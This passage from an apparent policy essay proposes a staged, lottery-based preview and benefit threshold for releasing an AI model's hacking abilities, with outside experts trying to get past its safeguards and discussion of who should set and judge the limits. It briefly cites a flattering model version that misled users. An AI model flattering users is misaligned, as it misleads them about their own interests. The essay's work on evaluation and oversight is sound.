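| Duration | 12 weeks, of which the last eight count |
| Stopping | The developer suspends access within a day if the model breaches a harm limit |
| Extension | One further 12 weeks, with 50 more organisations in each group |
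| Later withdrawal | Access returns to vetted organisations if the model seriously damages an outsider's systems, or if the developer cannot close a reusable way past the safeguards within three days |

The partners have to use the version meant for the public. Otherwise the developer could show a large benefit with a strong model and then release a weaker one. Only repairs to software that an organisation maintains alone count, so that one group's repairs don't leave fewer flaws for the other to fix. Independent reviewers decide which flaws are serious without knowing which model found them.

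At least 30 of the 100 applicants must be ordinary organisations, such as schools and local councils, with no specialist security staff. General access would bring in many more users like them. The first four weeks don't count because people need time to learn the model, and some of their early enthusiasm may fade.

The developer should be able to explain the 15 points better than anyone can explain the 50 percent in SCS. It could ask security teams beforehand how much improvement would make the new model worth adopting, much as pain researchers asked patients what counted as "much improved". The threshold should also be higher when more risk remains after a system meets the harm limits.

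Most of the evidence on misuse has to come from the outside experts, since a quiet preview among trusted partners shows little about what attackers will do.

The model passes if the whole confidence interval for its advantage lies above 15 points and fails if the whole interval lies below 15. If the interval includes 15, the preview continues for another 12 weeks, after which anything short of a pass counts as a failure.

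Suppose the results vary between organisations with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 50 organisations in each group, the margin of error is about 11 points, which allows for looking at the results twice. After 12 weeks, the model therefore passes if its measured advantage is at least 26 points and fails if the advantage is 4 points or less. After an extension, with 100 organisations in each group, the margin falls to about 8 points and the pass mark to 23.

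The developer can calculate beforehand how often this rule would lead to mistakes about benefit. A model with a true advantage of 30 points would pass about 98 percent of the time, and one with an advantage of exactly 15 would pass about 2.5 percent of the time. A model with a true advantage of 20 points would pass only about a quarter of the time, even though it is above the threshold. The rule is strict about uncertain benefits because wide access to the model could help attackers. For a less dangerous system, a best estimate above 15 might be enough.

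### Three possible results

In a trial that passes, repairs rise by 52 percent among organisations with the new model and by 21 percent in the comparison group. The advantage is 31 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 20 to 42. The experts find no reusable way past the safeguards, and the model damages nobody's systems, so the developer can open access to everyone.

In a trial that fails the benefit threshold, repairs rise by 25 percent with the new model and by 23 percent without it, an advantage of 2 percentage points with an interval from −9 to 13. The developer withholds access to the model's hacking abilities even though the model has met both harm limits, because some risk remains and the public would be accepting it for very little extra protection. The developer can still release the model with those abilities blocked, since the threshold applies only to access to them.

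The model would also fail, even with a 40-point advantage, if an expert got past the safeguards in week nine. The developer could then repair the safeguards and ask new experts to attack them for another 2,000 hours. It would have to publish the results of both rounds, since passing on the second try is weaker evidence than passing on the first.

**An ambiguous result.** Repairs rise by 41 percent with the new model and by 23 percent without it. The advantage is 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 29, so the preview continues. After another 12 weeks, with twice as many organisations, the advantage is 19 points, with an interval from 11 to 27, so the model does not pass.

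The developer will object that its best estimate was above the threshold both times, and it may be right that the model deserved to pass. But the terms were clear before anyone had a result to defend, and a judge who relaxes them now will find it hard to refuse the next developer the same exception. The partners can keep using the model while the developer improves it, so some of its value is preserved. The developer can also argue for a different threshold for its next model.

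The delay is likely to be the largest drawback of this rule. If the model would stay useful for two years, waiting 12 weeks loses about 12 percent of its benefit. In the earlier example with a specificity of 50 percent, the trial would still gain about 0.09. If a better model would replace it after six months, the delay loses 46 percent of the benefit, and the trial loses more than it gains. With these figures, the model has to stay useful for a little over a year before a 12-week preview is worthwhile.

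A 13-day preview, like that of GPT-5.6, would be worth the delay even for a model that stayed useful for only nine weeks, if the preview were equally accurate. But two weeks is too short to learn whether a benefit lasts. A better way to reduce what the public loses by waiting is to release a version with its hacking abilities blocked to everyone on the first day, so that people wait only for those abilities.

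### Who should judge

In SCS, several parties with different interests share the decision. Patients report their pain, clinicians judge the trial, and health services or insurers decide what to pay for. A patient may want the implant badly, and a manufacturer earns money from each one. Clinicians may also have ties to manufacturers. TRIAL-STIM reports such ties for six of its 17 authors, though the study had independent funding.

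Duarte and colleagues point out that ending routine trials would not affect the income of clinicians in the English health service. Where doctors earn a fee for each procedure, they may have a financial reason to favour both stages. That incentive doesn't make their judgement wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to see the pain scores.

An AI developer usually has more control over its release gate. It chooses the threshold, runs many of the tests, interprets the results, and earns the revenue if the model passes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing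 development, and often did not specify who made the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Those scores measure written commitments. A company may be more careful in practice, and it may have changed its policies since the assessment. Still, an outsider cannot hold a developer to a commitment it never wrote down. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which means much of the improvement would require no new ideas.

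In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limit: *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits for AI. They add that a limit can give a company a reason to produce a low estimate of its risk, so whoever sets the limit should not rely only on the developer's own figures.

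Outside evaluators could do the measuring. They have less to gain from a release than the developer does, and one evaluator could apply the same test to several developers. But if a developer hires the evaluator and can replace it, the evaluator has a reason to favor the developer. A public body could instead assign evaluators from an approved list, charge developers a standard fee and guarantee that the results will be published.

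Government has legal powers and intelligence about attackers that private evaluators lack, but letting it decide alone has serious drawbacks. Officials may be slow, and they risk more blame for approving a harmful model than for delaying a useful one. If they choose who gets early access, they can favour companies they like. Large companies may also shape the rules in their own interest. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge this danger, though they still recommend official approval.

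OpenAI objected to making the government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview permanent because the arrangement kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a faster launch, but its point about defenders is fair, because they lose protection while they wait and attackers may already have other tools. OpenAI also said it was working with the government on a repeatable process for later releases, so its objection is compatible with a test that has known rules and a deadline.

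In the cyber-defence case, a public body could set the threshold and the harm limits, and an assigned evaluator could measure the results. The lottery would choose the partners, so officials could not reserve places for favoured companies. The government would have 14 days after the results to block the release, and it would have to give a reason connected to a harm limit. It could withhold secret details, but an independent panel with security clearance should be able to review them. If the 14 days passed without an objection, the developer could go ahead.

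This arrangement would still depend on the competence of the public body and the evaluator. It would also be too expensive for most AI products. For an acne-prescribing system like the one in Utah, a state regulator and a sample of checked cases may be enough.

### Objections

Competition weakens the case for a trial. A developer that spends 12 weeks in a preview may lose customers to a rival that skips it, and the rival's model may be just as dangerous. In the example with 50 percent specificity, suppose a rival would cause the same harm anyway half the time. The trial then prevents an expected loss of 0.125 instead of 0.25. This still leaves a net gain of 0.06 if *c* stays at 0.02, but losing customers could easily cancel it out.

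A single company may therefore have good reason to refuse a rule that would benefit everyone if all companies followed it. This is a reason to apply the rule to every developer that sells such models in a country, though it would not bind foreign developers who sell elsewhere or anyone who publishes open weights from abroad. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already judge risk partly by comparison with their competitors. That protects a careful company from falling behind, but it also allows the whole industry to lower its standards.

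A benefit threshold is easiest to defend when people outside the transaction bear much of the risk because, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out, refusing to buy a system does not protect people from harm when others use it. The threshold is harder to defend when a model can hurt only its users, unless it misleads them about their own interests, as the flattering version of GPT-4o could. Users can judge the benefit of most products for themselves, and a government that required proof of a writing assistant's benefit would mainly get in the way.

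A harder version of this objection is that nobody can measure benefits that nobody has thought of yet. People often find the best uses of a general-purpose technology after its release, and a preview with 50 security teams would miss them. The immediate release of the rest of the model helps, but some valuable uses might need the blocked abilities, and the rule would block those uses too. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm the same abilities could do, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

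Passing a gate can also make people careless. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out unknown risks. Suppose the developer monitors the model less after a pass and customers stop checking its work, so a bad system causes a loss of 9 instead of 5. The trial's gain of 0.185 then becomes a loss of 0.015, and the developer would have been slightly better off releasing the model without a trial and monitoring it closely.

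Publishing the gate's error rates with each result would make overconfidence less likely. A hospital deciding how closely to supervise the model would learn more from "passed, but a test like this misses half of bad systems" than from "passed". The pass should apply only to the version tested and expire after a year, or sooner if the developer adds a major new ability. The developer should also have to keep monitoring at the preview level until evidence from general use shows that less would be enough.
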